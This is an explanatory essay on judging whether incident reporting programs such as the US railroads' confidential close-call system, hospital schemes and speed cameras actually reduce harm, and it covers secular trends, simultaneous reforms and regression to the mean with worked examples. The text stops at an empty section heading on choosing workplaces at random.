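# How to tell whether an incident reporting program has improved safety

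## What would it mean for a reporting program to have improved safety?

A reporting program is a scheme in which people report unsafe events or conditions, someone analyses the reports, and fixes follow. Airlines, hospitals, railroads, chemical plants and nuclear operators run such programs. The best known is probably the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 and which has received more than two million reports. Reports can concern accidents, which are the harmful events a program exists to prevent, or near misses, which could have caused harm but did not (railroads call them close calls). Near misses are useful because there are so many of them. *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) cites estimates of up to 300 for every harmful event.

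Aviation's good record persuaded many hospitals to set up reporting programs. These take a good deal of staff time. Stavropoulou and colleagues quote an estimate that reporting in the British National Health Service takes the equivalent of 1,184 employees doing nothing but filling in incident forms. So it is reasonable to ask whether a program has reduced accidents, and by how much. A fall in accidents after a program starts is not enough to show that the program caused it, since accidents also fall for other reasons.

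The question now also arises for artificial intelligence. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended adverse event reporting for AI, arguing that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm once the technology is in wide use. California and the European Union have both passed laws that require reporting of serious incidents, and some researchers also want confidential schemes like those in aviation. These arrangements are too new to have much of a record, but it makes sense to think about evaluation early, because evaluators need accident counts from before a program starts, and these are hard to reconstruct later.

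### A confidential program on US railroads

The Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) is a good running example because its sponsor, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), commissioned an evaluation before the first site opened. Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019) describe the program's origins in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*. In 2002, FRA researchers noticed that human-factor accidents had not improved much in a decade. The agency's accident database recorded what had happened but not why, and the people who knew why had reasons to keep quiet. Railroads disciplined employees for breaking safety rules, and a 1908 law compensates injured workers only if the railroad was legally negligent, which gives each side a financial motive to blame the other.

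C3RS offers employees protection in exchange for information. An engineer who misses a temporary speed restriction, or a maintenance worker who finds that nobody has protected a stretch of track against trains, sends a report to a third party outside the railroad. According to NASA, most current agreements give employees 48 hours or three business days to report if they want a waiver from discipline. Staff at the third party interview the reporter where they can, merge reports about the same event, remove identifying details and pass the result to a peer review team at the railroad. The team, made up of union representatives, managers and an FRA inspector, looks for the causes by asking a series of "why" questions and recommends corrective actions, such as a new procedure, a repair or a redesign. Middle and senior managers, who form a "support team" at most sites, decide which actions to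 carry out.

The protection covers only the events listed in a written agreement at each railroad. When management already knows about an event, the employee can avoid discipline only if nobody was injured and the event was too minor for the railroad to have to report it to FRA. FRA waives the rule that would otherwise require a railroad to suspend an engineer's certification for certain violations.

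Four pilot sites joined over four years, each for a five-year trial:

| Pilot site | Start | Employees who could report (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific, North Platte (freight) | February 2007 | 2,500 |
| Canadian Pacific, Chicago area (freight) | April 2008 | 350 |
| New Jersey Transit (passenger) | October 2009 | 1,700 |
| Amtrak, selected yards (passenger) | February 2011 | 1,400 |

The federal Bureau of Transportation Statistics was the third party at the first three sites. NASA took that role at Amtrak, the fourth, and later at every site. At the railroads' request, the evaluators concealed which results came from which site, so "Site 1" in their findings could be any of the four. Ranney and colleagues reported fewer derailments at three sites "in the presence of" C3RS, which leaves open whether C3RS caused the decrease.

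### The chain from an event to an accident that does not happen

A report prevents an accident only if several steps succeed. Someone must notice an unsafe event and report it. Analysts must find its cause. Managers must adopt a corrective action and carry it out. The action must make the hazard rarer or less dangerous in daily work, and the hazard must be one that would otherwise have caused accidents. A program can fail at any of these steps even if the others go well.

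Reporting fails when employees do not trust the program or do not know about it. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) found both problems at three terminals of a large freight railroad. The pilot was due to last twelve months, the same length as earlier safety initiatives that the company had started and then dropped, and the evaluators suspected that employees expected it to be dropped too. People who joined after the two-day introduction missed the training.

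Analysis fails when reports lack detail or arrive late. Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, heard complaints about both problems across the wider program. Even a good analysis may not lead to action. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, a study of hospital reporting, cites earlier research in which only 3 percent of processed incident reports included a written recommendation for preventing a recurrence.

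A corrective action can also be too weak to matter. Multer and colleagues classified the corrective actions that railroads had documented, and only 15.5 percent were engineering changes, which are generally the strongest kind because they depend least on someone remembering to do the right thing. Another 43.5 percent were administrative or organisational, 27.2 percent were symbolic (in safety engineering this usually means signs, signals and warnings) and 13.8 percent were behavioral. Training is a common remedy in hospitals, but it sometimes has no measurable effect. In a Canadian hospital that Stavropoulou and colleagues discuss, educational sessions on preventing transfusions of the wrong blood type did not change the rate of such events.

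Some fixes work where they are made but are not adopted elsewhere. A review team in the 2026 freight pilot replaced outdated terminology at its own terminal and agreed, when asked, that other terminals probably had the same problem, but it had not proposed a wider change. A fix can also eliminate a hazard without changing the accident total much. If the hazard accounts for 2 percent of a railroad's accidents, eliminating it lowers the total by 2 percent, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year variation.

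Hospital data suggest that few harm events lead to changes. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) identified 266 harm events among patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people, and asked the hospitals what they had done about each one. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports the results, and the counts here come from a trade news article, Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems had missed 49 percent of the events and captured 94 (35 percent), and the investigators could not tell for the other 16 percent. The investigators had enough information to follow up 48 of the captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of those and made improvements after 11. If hospitals acted on the other captured events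 at the same rate, about 8 percent of all the harm events led to a change. The figure for staff reports alone is probably lower, because record reviews and patient monitoring had caught most of the 94.

A program might improve safety by routes outside this chain. The designers of C3RS also expected employees to become more alert to hazards, and relations between workers and managers to improve, whether or not any particular report led to a fix. A program with few completed corrective actions could therefore, in principle, still reduce accidents. This makes it harder to rule out an effect by inspecting the links in the chain, and is one reason to measure accidents directly.

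### Reporting, fixes and harm

People who ask whether a reporting program works may be asking whether it increases reporting, produces fixes, or reduces harm. These questions can have different answers, but people often treat studies of one as evidence about another.

Reporting is the easiest to measure. In 2012, Cochrane, an organisation that compiles systematic reviews of medical evidence, published a review of ways to get clinicians to report more, summarised in *Are interventions to improve clinical incidence reporting effective?* The reviewers accepted only randomised trials, before-and-after studies with a comparison group, and studies with repeated measurements before and after a start date. Four studies qualified, none of them a randomised trial. Two found a significant rise in reporting, in one case only from the ninth month, and the reviewers declined to draw conclusions for practice.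 All four studies measured reporting rates, not harm, so the review is not evidence that reporting does not improve safety.

A rise in reporting is also a poor guide to harm. HHS OIG's 2012 report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that hospital reporting systems captured 14 percent of harm events. The later study's figure was 94 out of 266, or 35 percent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later one includes surveillance systems other than incident reporting. Over roughly the same period, the share of hospitalised Medicare patients who suffered harm went from 27 percent in October 2008 to about 25 percent in October 2018, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*. Hospitals therefore seem to have become considerably better at recording harm, while the share of patients harmed changed little.

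There is more evidence on fixes. Stavropoulou and colleagues reviewed 43 studies of hospital and national reporting systems, 35 of which looked at effects. In 33 of those 35, they found direct improvements to procedures or settings, such as bar codes for blood transfusions, standard prescription forms, and new labels on syringes. They found little evidence that patients came to less harm, even though they selected studies for relevance and did not screen them for quality.

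The positive results are hard to interpret. Twelve studies reported training staff in response to incidents, but only one checked whether the training had worked. That study, from a British children's hospital, found fewer errors after nurses were trained to give intravenous drugs. But nurses were taking over the task from doctors at the time, and according to the study, they had better ways of catching errors. A US network of 36 hospitals and affiliates reported a 26 percent fall in death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were, after it introduced a reporting system. It acknowledged that it was running several other improvement efforts at the time and could not credit the reporting system alone.

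More recent reviews have not filled the gap. *Effectiveness of Incident Reporting Tools in Ensuring Patient Safety* (2025) selected eight studies from 4,305 records and concentrated on what helps a reporting tool work, such as organisational culture, system design and follow-up. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* (Beecham, Brady and colleagues, 2025) examined how maternity units report incidents and noted that under-reporting and a lack of feedback persist. The 2026 evaluation of the freight railroad pilot dealt with how the pilot was going and did not analyse accidents. Most studies have not measured harm in a way that could detect an effect, so this evidence does not show that reporting programs fail to reduce harm.

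### The effect as a difference between two rates

To measure an effect on harm, one first has to define it. The definition used here compares the accident rate with the program to the rate in the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same railroad or hospital over the same period without the program. A rate is the number of accidents divided by exposure, the amount of activity in which accidents could occur, such as train-miles. In symbols:

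effect = (rate with the program) − (rate without the program)

A negative effect is an improvement. The difficulty is that a railroad either has the program in a given year or does not, so only one of the two rates ever appears in its records. Take two imaginary rail yards in the same year, with accidents per million train-miles:

| Yard | Rate with the program | Rate without the program | Effect |
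|---|---|---|---|
| North, which has the program | 8 (in the records) | 9 (unknown) | −1 |
| South, which does not | 9 (unknown) | 11 (in the records) | −2 |

Filling in the whole table would require observing the same year both with and without the program. A real evaluator has only the 8 and the 11. Subtracting one from the other suggests that the program prevented 3 accidents per million train-miles, but its true effect at North was to prevent 1. The other 2 arise because North would have been the safer yard even without the program (9 against 11).

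Comparing North's rate with its own past rate does not necessarily show the program's effect. Suppose the rate was 12 in the year before the program. It then fell by 4, to 8, but it would have fallen to 9 without the program, so the program accounts for only 1 of the 4. Every method of evaluation is a way of estimating what the rate would have been without the program, and each relies on some assumption that the accident records alone cannot confirm.

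A program's effect also depends on what safety measures would be in place without it. The railroads in C3RS already had safety programs, and NASA describes C3RS as an addition to them. Without C3RS, a participating site would still have had its usual rules, inspections and discipline, so the effect of C3RS is whatever it added to those. The same program might achieve more at a company that had no safety programs before.

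The effect of having a program is different from the effect of adding one feature to it. Someone deciding whether to make an existing program confidential needs to compare confidential reporting with ordinary reporting, and comparing a program with no program will not help much. Several of the studies that Stavropoulou and colleagues reviewed concern features. One found that US nursing homes that used a structured computer form for patients' falls had more complete records than homes that used open-ended descriptions. That is useful to a nursing home choosing a form, but it does not show whether reporting falls makes them less common.

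C3RS has the opposite limitation. Ranney and colleagues list seven key mechanisms, including the third party, confidentiality and protection from discipline, the joint review teams, and FRA's involvement. The pilot sites adopted these as a package, so even a perfect estimate of the effect at those sites would apply only to the whole package. A railroad could not use it to predict what would happen if it kept the review teams but dropped the protection from discipline.

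## Would accidents have fallen without the program?

Many accident rates were already falling before the reporting program began, because equipment improves, old machines go out of use, and people learn from past accidents. The simplest assumption, that the rate would have stayed the same without the program, is therefore often wrong. A long-run rise or fall that was under way regardless of the program is called a secular trend. A simultaneous intervention is another safety measure or an outside shock that arrives at about the same time as the program. Either can produce a fall in accidents that looks like the program's effect.

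### How a steady decline imitates an effect

Suppose a railroad's accident rate falls by 5 percent every year. After five years the railroad starts a reporting program that has no effect, and the rate keeps falling at the same pace.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program | 100.0 | 95.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 81.5 | 90.5 |
| After the program starts | 77.4 | 73.5 | 69.8 | 66.3 | 63.0 | 70.0 |

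The average after the start is about 23 percent lower than the average before. Each year in the bottom row comes five years after the one above it, so its rate is 0.95⁵, or 0.774, times as high. In general, if the rate falls by a fraction *r* each year and the evaluator averages *n* years on each side, the apparent improvement is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A decline of 2 percent a year would still give an apparent improvement of almost 10 percent over the same ten years.

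Evaluators prefer to average over long periods because accidents are rare and yearly figures are erratic, but longer periods make this error worse. With ten years on each side, the useless program would seem to have cut accidents by 40 percent. A significance test does not help either, because it only assesses whether chance could explain the fall, and in this example the fall is real but unrelated to the program. Segmented regression is a better approach because it estimates the earlier trend and compares later years with its continuation.

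Trends can also hide a benefit. If accidents had been rising by 5 percent a year and a program prevented a fifth of them, the average for the five years after it began would still be about 2 percent higher than for the five years before, and the program would look useless. Allowing for a trend can also turn an apparent benefit into an apparent harm. *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* describes a trial in which an intervention seemed to have a small benefit. The outcome was also improving in groups that had not yet received the intervention, and once the analysts allowed for this, the estimate suggested harm, though the uncertainty was wide enough to include a benefit.

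### Which years count as "before"

To project a trend, an evaluator has to choose which past years to use. For example, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (2008), a preliminary report on C3RS, charts US railroad accidents caused by human factors per million train-miles. The rate fell markedly from 1980 to 1985, then showed no statistically significant fall through 2005.

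An invented series with roughly this shape shows how much the choice matters. In it, the rate drops evenly from 3.0 in 1980 to 1.5 in 1985 and stays there until 2005. A program starts in 2007, and the rate in 2010 is 1.2.

| Assumption about 2010 without the program | Expected rate | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| The level of 1985–2005 continues | 1.50 | −0.30 |
| A straight line through 1980–2005 continues | 1.07 | +0.13 |
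| The rate returns to its 1980–2005 average | 1.67 | −0.47 |

Depending on the assumption, the same accident record makes the program look helpful, slightly harmful or very helpful. The first assumption seems the most reasonable here, since the early fall had ended two decades before the program. The agency also had reason to expect the plateau to last, because it believed improvements in technology and process were approaching their limits. But a test that finds no significant fall does not show that the rate was perfectly flat, and a national plateau may not describe four particular sites. It is best to choose the baseline before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to pick the one that gives the preferred answer.

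### Two hospital programs in Britain

Evaluators of the two British hospital programs described here could check whether harm was falling anyway. Both programs were broader than incident reporting, but evaluating them raised the same problem of telling whether the program had caused any improvement.

The Safer Patients Initiative tried to make whole hospitals safer by working with senior leaders and changing specific tasks such as monitoring patients, prescribing and hand hygiene. According to Benning (2011), in *Evaluating Interventions to Make Healthcare Safer*, the first phase began in 2005 with four hospitals and aimed to halve adverse events. Each hospital received £775,000. The second phase ran from March 2007 to September 2008 in 20 hospitals. Independent researchers measured the same things before and after each phase, in participating hospitals and in hospitals outside the program.

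Benning, Ghaleb and colleagues (2011), in *Large scale organisational intervention to improve patient safety in four UK hospitals*, compared the first four hospitals with 18 others. Benning, Dixon-Woods and colleagues (2011), in *Multiple component patient safety intervention in English hospitals*, compared nine hospitals from the second phase with nine matched ones. Some of their results were:

| Measure | Program hospitals | Comparison hospitals |
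|---|---|---|
| Staff recorded breathing rate, 6–12 hours after admission (phase 1) | 37% → 78% | 40% → 69% |
| Staff used a severity score for pneumonia (phase 1) | 2% → 9% | 2% → 23% |
| Staff used a severity score for pneumonia (phase 2) | 2% → 42% | 2% → 21% |
| Deaths among the medical patients reviewed (phase 2) | 10.3% → 6.1% | 17.3% → 21.4% |

The recording of breathing rates rose by 41 percentage points in the four program hospitals and by 29 points in the comparison hospitals over the same period. The difference of about 12 points was statistically significant, so the program may well have helped, but by much less than a study of the program hospitals alone would have suggested.

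The pneumonia figures are less clear. The program hospitals improved more than the comparison hospitals in the second phase and less in the first, but neither difference was statistically significant. The samples were small (50 to 60 patients per group in each period of the second phase), so a real effect could easily have gone undetected. The difference in deaths appears to favour the program, but changes in avoidable deaths could not explain it, and reviewers judged fewer than 8 percent of the deaths avoidable.

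The result was clearer for hospital infections, which the program also targeted. Use of soap and alcohol hand rub rose sharply in the second phase, and infections with two common hospital bacteria, MRSA and *Clostridium difficile*, fell. Both changes were similar in the program and comparison hospitals. Benning, Dixon-Woods and colleagues acknowledged that they might have reached a different conclusion without the comparison hospitals. The Health Foundation's *Safer Patients Initiative* (2011), a summary by the charity that funded the program, also reports that the evaluation detected no significant additional effect.

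Most evaluations have no comparison group measured over the same period. Benning reviewed 245 recent studies of patient safety interventions and found that 175, or 71 percent, lacked one.

The other program, Matching Michigan, ran in English intensive care units from April 2009 to March 2011. It tried to repeat the success of a US project in Michigan that had greatly reduced bloodstream infections from central venous catheters (tubes that deliver drugs into large veins). Staff learned precautions such as disinfecting the skin with chlorhexidine, using full sterile drapes and removing catheters as early as possible. They also worked on teamwork and safety culture, and reported infections to a national database. Of England's 223 intensive care units, 215 submitted data.

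In adult units the infection rate fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, so by the usual standards the program was a success. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, a later study, describes this as a 60 percent reduction that followed both the program and changes across the whole health system.

But the units had joined in groups at different times, so the evaluators could compare the groups. Each group began counting infections some months before its training in the precautions. When a later group joined, its infection rate was already close to the previous group's rate after training. The decline also did not speed up once units had been trained. Infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care fell at a similar pace to the rest, although the program did not target them. The evaluators concluded that the reduction was probably part of a wider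 trend.

Researchers who visited the units found a likely reason. *Explaining Matching Michigan* reports that staff knew and widely used the recommended precautions in every unit the researchers observed, including two outside the program. In 11 of the 17 participating units in the study, the main or only response to the program was a new system for collecting infection data. In those units, the program seems to have changed how staff counted infections more than how they cared for patients.

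### Why improvements tend to arrive together

Programs often start when safety is already improving. Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015), in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*, call this the "rising tide". Public and professional concern about a problem leads someone to fund a program and an evaluation. The same concern leads other hospitals, regulators and professional bodies to act, often with similar methods, so harm falls at sites with and without the program.

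To reduce hospital infections, England started a national hand-washing campaign in 2004 and a government program in 2005, and Parliament passed a Health Act in 2006. *National observational study to evaluate the Cleanyourhands campaign (NOSEC)* found that hospitals' purchases of soap and hand rub rose from 22 to 60 millilitres per patient per day. Bloodstream infections with MRSA fell by about half, from 1.88 to 0.91 per 10,000 bed-days. A hospital that joined the Safer Patients Initiative during those years would probably have bought more soap even without the initiative.

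A large American campaign, the Partnership for Patients, shows the same pattern. It began in 2011 and aimed to reduce ten kinds of harm, as well as readmissions. Fornango, Tignini and colleagues (2015) report in *Project Evaluation Activity in Support of Partnership for Patients* that harm fell by about 17 percent between 2010 and 2013. In most of their comparisons, hospitals inside and outside the campaign's networks both improved, with no detectable difference between them. The campaign's designers had chosen harms that hospitals already knew how to reduce. One was early delivery of babies without a medical reason, which the campaign made a target only in early 2012. The rate of such deliveries had already fallen steeply from 2009 through 2011, and it levelled off in 2012.

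A general improvement in safety can hide the effect of a program that works. If most hospitals have already adopted the easiest precautions, a further program has less left to improve and may achieve less with the same effort. But it can still show an effect. Chen and colleagues cite an evaluation of surgical team training in which the annual death rate in the comparison group fell by 7 percent, and the trained group still did significantly better.

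If safety is already improving across a health system and a program adds nothing measurable, the program may not be worth its cost there at that time. It might still be worthwhile in a country where nobody else is working on the problem. The original Michigan project, for example, may have achieved more than Matching Michigan, its English counterpart, partly because Michigan hospitals began with more infections (7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days), while English hospitals had already been working on infection control for several years.

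### When the trend is partly the program's own effect

Subtracting the general trend assumes that the program did not contribute to it, but sometimes it did. Other sites may copy the program's methods, or managers may make changes as soon as they hear that the program is coming. These effects on sites that are supposed to be without the program are called spillover, and when they occur, subtracting the whole trend understates the program's benefit.

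Suppose the rate of harm falls from 10 to 7 at sites with a program and from 10 to 8 at other sites. Subtracting one fall from the other gives an effect of 1. But perhaps half of the fall at the other sites came from copying the program, and without the program the rate would have fallen to 9 at every site. Then the program lowered the rate by 2 at its own sites and by 1 at the others. The subtraction misses half of the effect at the program's own sites and all of the effect at the others.

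This could have happened in Matching Michigan, because the training materials were on a public website from the start and units waiting to join may have tried to improve before their turn came. The evaluators thought the program probably made more than a trivial contribution to the wider trend. But the government had published guidance on catheter care in 2007, before it announced the program. The program's share of the 60 percent drop is unknown, partly because England had no earlier national count of catheter infections that could show whether they were already falling.

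A program cannot have caused an improvement that began before anyone had heard of it, so timing is useful evidence. Data from sites the program did not reach also help. Chen and colleagues use both kinds of evidence to assess the second phase of the Safer Patients Initiative. Patient monitoring had begun to improve before the program started, and infections were falling all over England. Chen and colleagues also consider spillover very unlikely because the researchers chose the comparison hospitals afterwards and took the data from existing records, so these hospitals could not have known they were part of a study.

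This last argument seems too strong, because a hospital can pick up ideas from a program without knowing about a study. Benning points out that several national initiatives borrowed from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, the American organisation that helped to develop the Safer Patients Initiative. Benning adds that the institute's influence on policy grew around the time the program began, and suggests that this may not have been a coincidence. If so, the program may have helped to improve the hospitals it was later compared with, though nobody has measured by how much.

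### Reforms that always occur together

Evaluators often say that they have "adjusted for" other safety measures. This works only if the data include places or periods with one measure and not the other. Suppose a railroad introduces a reporting program and a new rule on rest hours at every yard on the same day, and accidents then fall by 3 per million train-miles. Leaving any trend aside, all the data can show is that

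effect of the program + effect of the rest rule = −3

The program might have prevented all 3 accidents, or it might have prevented 1 and the rule 2. It might even have added 1 accident while the rule prevented 4. All of these fit the records equally well. Data from a hundred more yards that did both on the same day would give a more precise estimate of their combined effect, but wouldn't show how much each contributed.

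Differences in content between yards would solve the problem. Suppose the railroad has four otherwise similar groups of yards, with these accident rates:

| | No rest rule | Rest rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reporting program | 12 | 10 |
| Reporting program | 11 | 9 |

The program now lowers the rate by 1 whether or not a yard has the rest rule, and the rule lowers it by 2. If the yards with both had a rate of 7 instead of 9, the two measures would reinforce each other.

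Differences in timing can also help. If the reporting program starts in 2010 and the rest rule in 2012, the rule cannot have caused any departure from the earlier trend in the first two years, unless managers acted on it in advance. But the gap has to be long enough for the program to take effect. In one of the hospital studies in the Cochrane review, even reporting did not rise until the ninth month, and fixes take longer than reports. If the program's benefits appear only in 2013, an evaluator could easily credit them to the rest rule.

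England's campaign against infections had some of this variation. Hospitals bought different amounts of hand rub at different times, so researchers could compare purchases with infection rates. According to *The effect of improved hand hygiene on nosocomial MRSA control*, the campaign's published evaluation linked larger purchases of hand rub to fewer MRSA infections, but only in the last four quarters of the study. The Health Act and visits by government improvement teams were also strongly correlated with the fall in infections. A national law is particularly hard to assess this way because it reaches every hospital at once, so its apparent effect may include the effects of anything else that changed nationally at the time. An AI incident reporting system that began alongside other new safety rules would raise the same difficulty.

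In 2008, the Federal Railroad Administration described C3RS as one of a series of innovations that it planned to fund and evaluate with railroads. The four pilot sites started over four years, so a single national event could not easily explain a fall in accidents at each site soon after its own start. But other measures that a railroad adopted when it joined C3RS could still explain such a fall. To separate their effects from the program's, an evaluator needs a record of what else each site changed and when, and preferably some sites that made the same changes without joining.

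## How much improvement should be expected after a disaster in any case?

Governments and companies often start reporting programs after a disaster, or try them first at the sites with the worst records. Accidents then usually fall, but some of that fall would have happened without the program, even if there were no long-run trend and no other reforms. A very bad year is usually due partly to bad luck, and the next year will probably have less of it. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In *Bias-by-selection*, the road safety engineer Ezra Hauer pointed out that accidents at sites chosen for their poor records will fall on average even when the remedy does nothing.

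### A bad year in an industry that never changes

Suppose an industry has a constant average of 4 accidents a year. If the accidents happen independently of one another, the yearly count will be between 2 and 6 about four-fifths of the time. Over ten years, the worst year will have about 7.3 accidents on average. If the industry starts a reporting program after that year and the program has no effect, it should still expect accidents to fall to 4 the next year, a drop of about 45 percent. After a year with 7 accidents, there is an 89 percent chance that the next year will have fewer.

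The expected number for the next year is 4, as in any ordinary year, because an unlucky year does not make the following one luckier than usual.

Single catastrophes are an extreme case. If a certain kind of disaster happens once every 20 years on average, there is a 61 percent chance that the ten years after one will pass without another. A program founded after the disaster could easily get the credit for those ten years, even if it had no effect.

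Real accident records show the same pattern. The table below covers 20,762 one-kilometre sections of highway in Ontario over two years, grouped by how many accidents each section had in the first year.

| Accidents in first year | Number of sections | Average in second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,859 | 0.40 | rise |
| 1 | 4,457 | 0.83 | −17% |
| 3 | 791 | 1.84 | −39% |
| 7 | 62 | 4.97 | −29% |
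| 10 or more (average 13.3) | 33 | 10.39 | −22% |

The average rose slightly, from 0.71 to 0.75 accidents per section, so the network as a whole did not become safer. Repairs may explain a little of the improvement at the worst sections, but they cannot explain why sections with no accidents in the first year had some in the second. The worst sections also stayed far above the network average, so their first-year totals reflected both bad luck and greater danger. To know how much improvement to expect at a bad site, an evaluator has to estimate how much of its record was due to each.

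### Separating bad luck from danger

*Empirical Bayes Approach to the Estimation of "Unsafety"* (Hauer, 1990) describes a way to do this by combining a site's own record with the records of similar sites. Suppose one rail yard records 20 events in a year, while similar yards average 10. The calculation goes as follows.

1. Choose a group of similar sites and find the average count. Here it is 10.
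2. Estimate how much the true rates differ between sites. The recorded counts vary more than the true rates do, because chance adds variation of its own. For independent events, the variance that chance adds equals the average count. If the recorded counts have a variance of 20, the true rates have a variance of 20 − 10 = 10.
3. Work out how much weight the group's average should get: average ÷ (average + variance of true rates) = 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5. The site's own record gets the rest.
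4. Combine the two: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15.
5. Adjust this figure for any trend and for changes in exposure, and compare the result with the count after the program starts.

With no trend and the same exposure, the yard should expect 15 events in the following year, a fall of 25 percent even without a program. If it starts a program and then records 12, the best estimate is that the program prevented 3 events, although the raw count fell by 8.

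The answer depends heavily on how much the sites really differ:

| Variance of true rates | Weight on the group average | Expected next count | Fall with nothing done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all sites equally dangerous) | 1.0 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 15 | 25% |
| 90 (sites very different) | 0.1 | 19 | 5% |

If all sites are equally dangerous, a count of 20 can only be bad luck. If they differ a lot, a high count probably comes from a dangerous site, and most of it will persist.

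The adjustment is larger for rare events. Hauer gives the example of an urban rail crossing with warning signs but no lights or gates, which had two accidents in five years. Similar crossings averaged about 0.12 accidents in five years. The estimate for this crossing is 0.48 accidents in five years, so accidents there should be expected to fall by about 76 percent even if the railroad installs something that has no effect.

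The main weakness of the method is that analysts who choose different groups of similar sites will get different estimates, as Hauer acknowledges. A narrowly defined group resembles the site more closely but may contain too few sites to give a reliable average and variance. Hauer's solution is a statistical model that predicts accidents from features such as traffic and the number of tracks. The model doesn't need a large group of near-identical sites, but fitting it still requires many sites. The United States has more than 200,000 rail crossings but far fewer rail yards of any one type, so it would be difficult to say how much of the later change at C3RS Site 1, which started with a high accident rate, was regression to the mean.

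### How much of the fall did speed cameras cause?

Speed cameras are a useful test case because authorities tend to put them where there have been many accidents. Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2004), in *Costing lives or saving lives*, studied 62 fixed cameras on British roads with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour. They compared the three years before each camera with up to three years after it. For each site, they predicted the number of accidents from the traffic, the type of road and the number of junctions, and then combined this prediction with the site's own record by Hauer's method. National accident figures supplied the trend. These were the results within 500 metres of the cameras:

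| | All injury accidents | Fatal and serious accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Observed change | −26% | −34% |
| Part due to regression to the mean | −5 points | −18 points |
| Part due to trend | +4 points | −5 points |
| Part due to the cameras | −25 points | −11 points |

For all injury accidents, the two corrections almost cancelled out, and the cameras seem to have caused nearly all of the fall. But five of the 25 points came from drivers switching to other roads, and some accidents may have moved to those roads too.

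Fatal and serious accidents fell by more, but over half of that fall was regression to the mean. The cameras reduced these accidents by an estimated 11 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 26 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase, so they may have had no effect. Regression was larger here mainly because serious accidents were much rarer (211 in the data, against 1,305 injury accidents in total), so chance had more influence on which sites looked bad. This is a problem for anyone evaluating a reporting program, because raw counts are most misleading for the accidents that people most want to prevent.

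Regression can also make a good program look bad. Mountain and colleagues mention newspaper reports that named the "worst" cameras, where serious accidents had increased. Some of those sites had probably been lucky for a few years beforehand. A reporting program that begins with volunteers who have unusually good records could look bad for the same reason.

Evaluators cannot apply a standard discount, because the effect varies so much from place to place. The York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership's *Road Safety Enforcement Reviews* (2025) include Newcastle University's analysis of mobile cameras at 49 sites. Casualties fell from 339 in the five years before the cameras to 209 in the five years after. The analysts attributed about 120 of the 130 fewer casualties to the cameras and about 10 to regression and trend. An earlier study by the same group, in the Northumbria police area,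 found a 32 percent fall, which shrank to 7 percent after similar adjustments.

### Choosing a fairer baseline

The simplest remedy is to compare the program's results with a longer period. In the imaginary industry that always averages 4 accidents a year, suppose again that the program starts just after the worst of ten years. The apparent effect of a useless program then depends on the baseline:

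| Baseline | Average accidents a year | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| The worst year alone | 7.3 | −45% |
| The last three years | 4.9 | −18% |
| The last five years | 4.4 | −8% |
| All ten years | 4.0 | none |
| The nine years before the worst one | 3.6 | +10% |

Longer baselines help with real data too, but they don't always remove the problem. On rural roads in Israel, stretches with at least one accident in a given year had 40 percent fewer accidents the next year. Among stretches that averaged at least one accident a year over six years, accidents still fell by 14 percent. A long baseline also makes it more important to allow for any trend.

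Another remedy, leaving out the disaster that prompted the program, overcorrects (last row of the table). Without the worst year, the remaining years before the program are slightly better than average, so a useless program seems to do harm. This may still be a sensible check, since a fall that still appears with the disaster left out is unlikely to be regression to the mean.

Where possible, the period between the decision to start a program and its actual start is a better baseline. The bad year that prompted the decision falls before this gap, so accidents in the gap should be close to the site's true average. Transport Scotland describes an analysis of 906 road sites that had a gap of at least six months. Accidents after treatment were 43 percent lower than in the period used to choose the sites, but only 23 percent lower than in the gap. The 20-point difference was apparently regression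 to the mean. However, gaps are usually short and contain few accidents. Managers may also start making improvements during the gap, and the comparison would then miss part of the benefit.

### Comparison sites with equally bad records

A comparison group solves the problem only if its members were also chosen after a bad period. *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?* (Graham, Naik and colleagues, 2019) compared 771 camera sites in England with 4,787 randomly chosen points on the same road networks. Official guidelines called for cameras mainly where there had been at least four fatal or serious collisions per kilometre in three years, and most random points would have had much better records. Compared with all the random points, the cameras seemed to reduce collisions by about 34 percent. Keeping only the points that resembled the camera sites in past collisions, traffic and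 road type lowered the estimate to about 18 percent, and adjusting for the remaining differences lowered it to about 15 percent.

Matching sites on a single bad year can introduce a new error. Suppose an evaluator matches the yard that recorded 20 events and should expect 15 with another yard that also recorded 20 but belongs to a safer group. In that group, the average is 5 and the true rates have a variance of 5. By Hauer's formula, the second yard should expect 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 12.5 events. It will probably improve more than the first, which would make a useless program at the first yard look harmful. Comparison sites should therefore resemble the program's sites in their usual level of risk as well as in their recent bad luck.

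### Choosing workplaces at random

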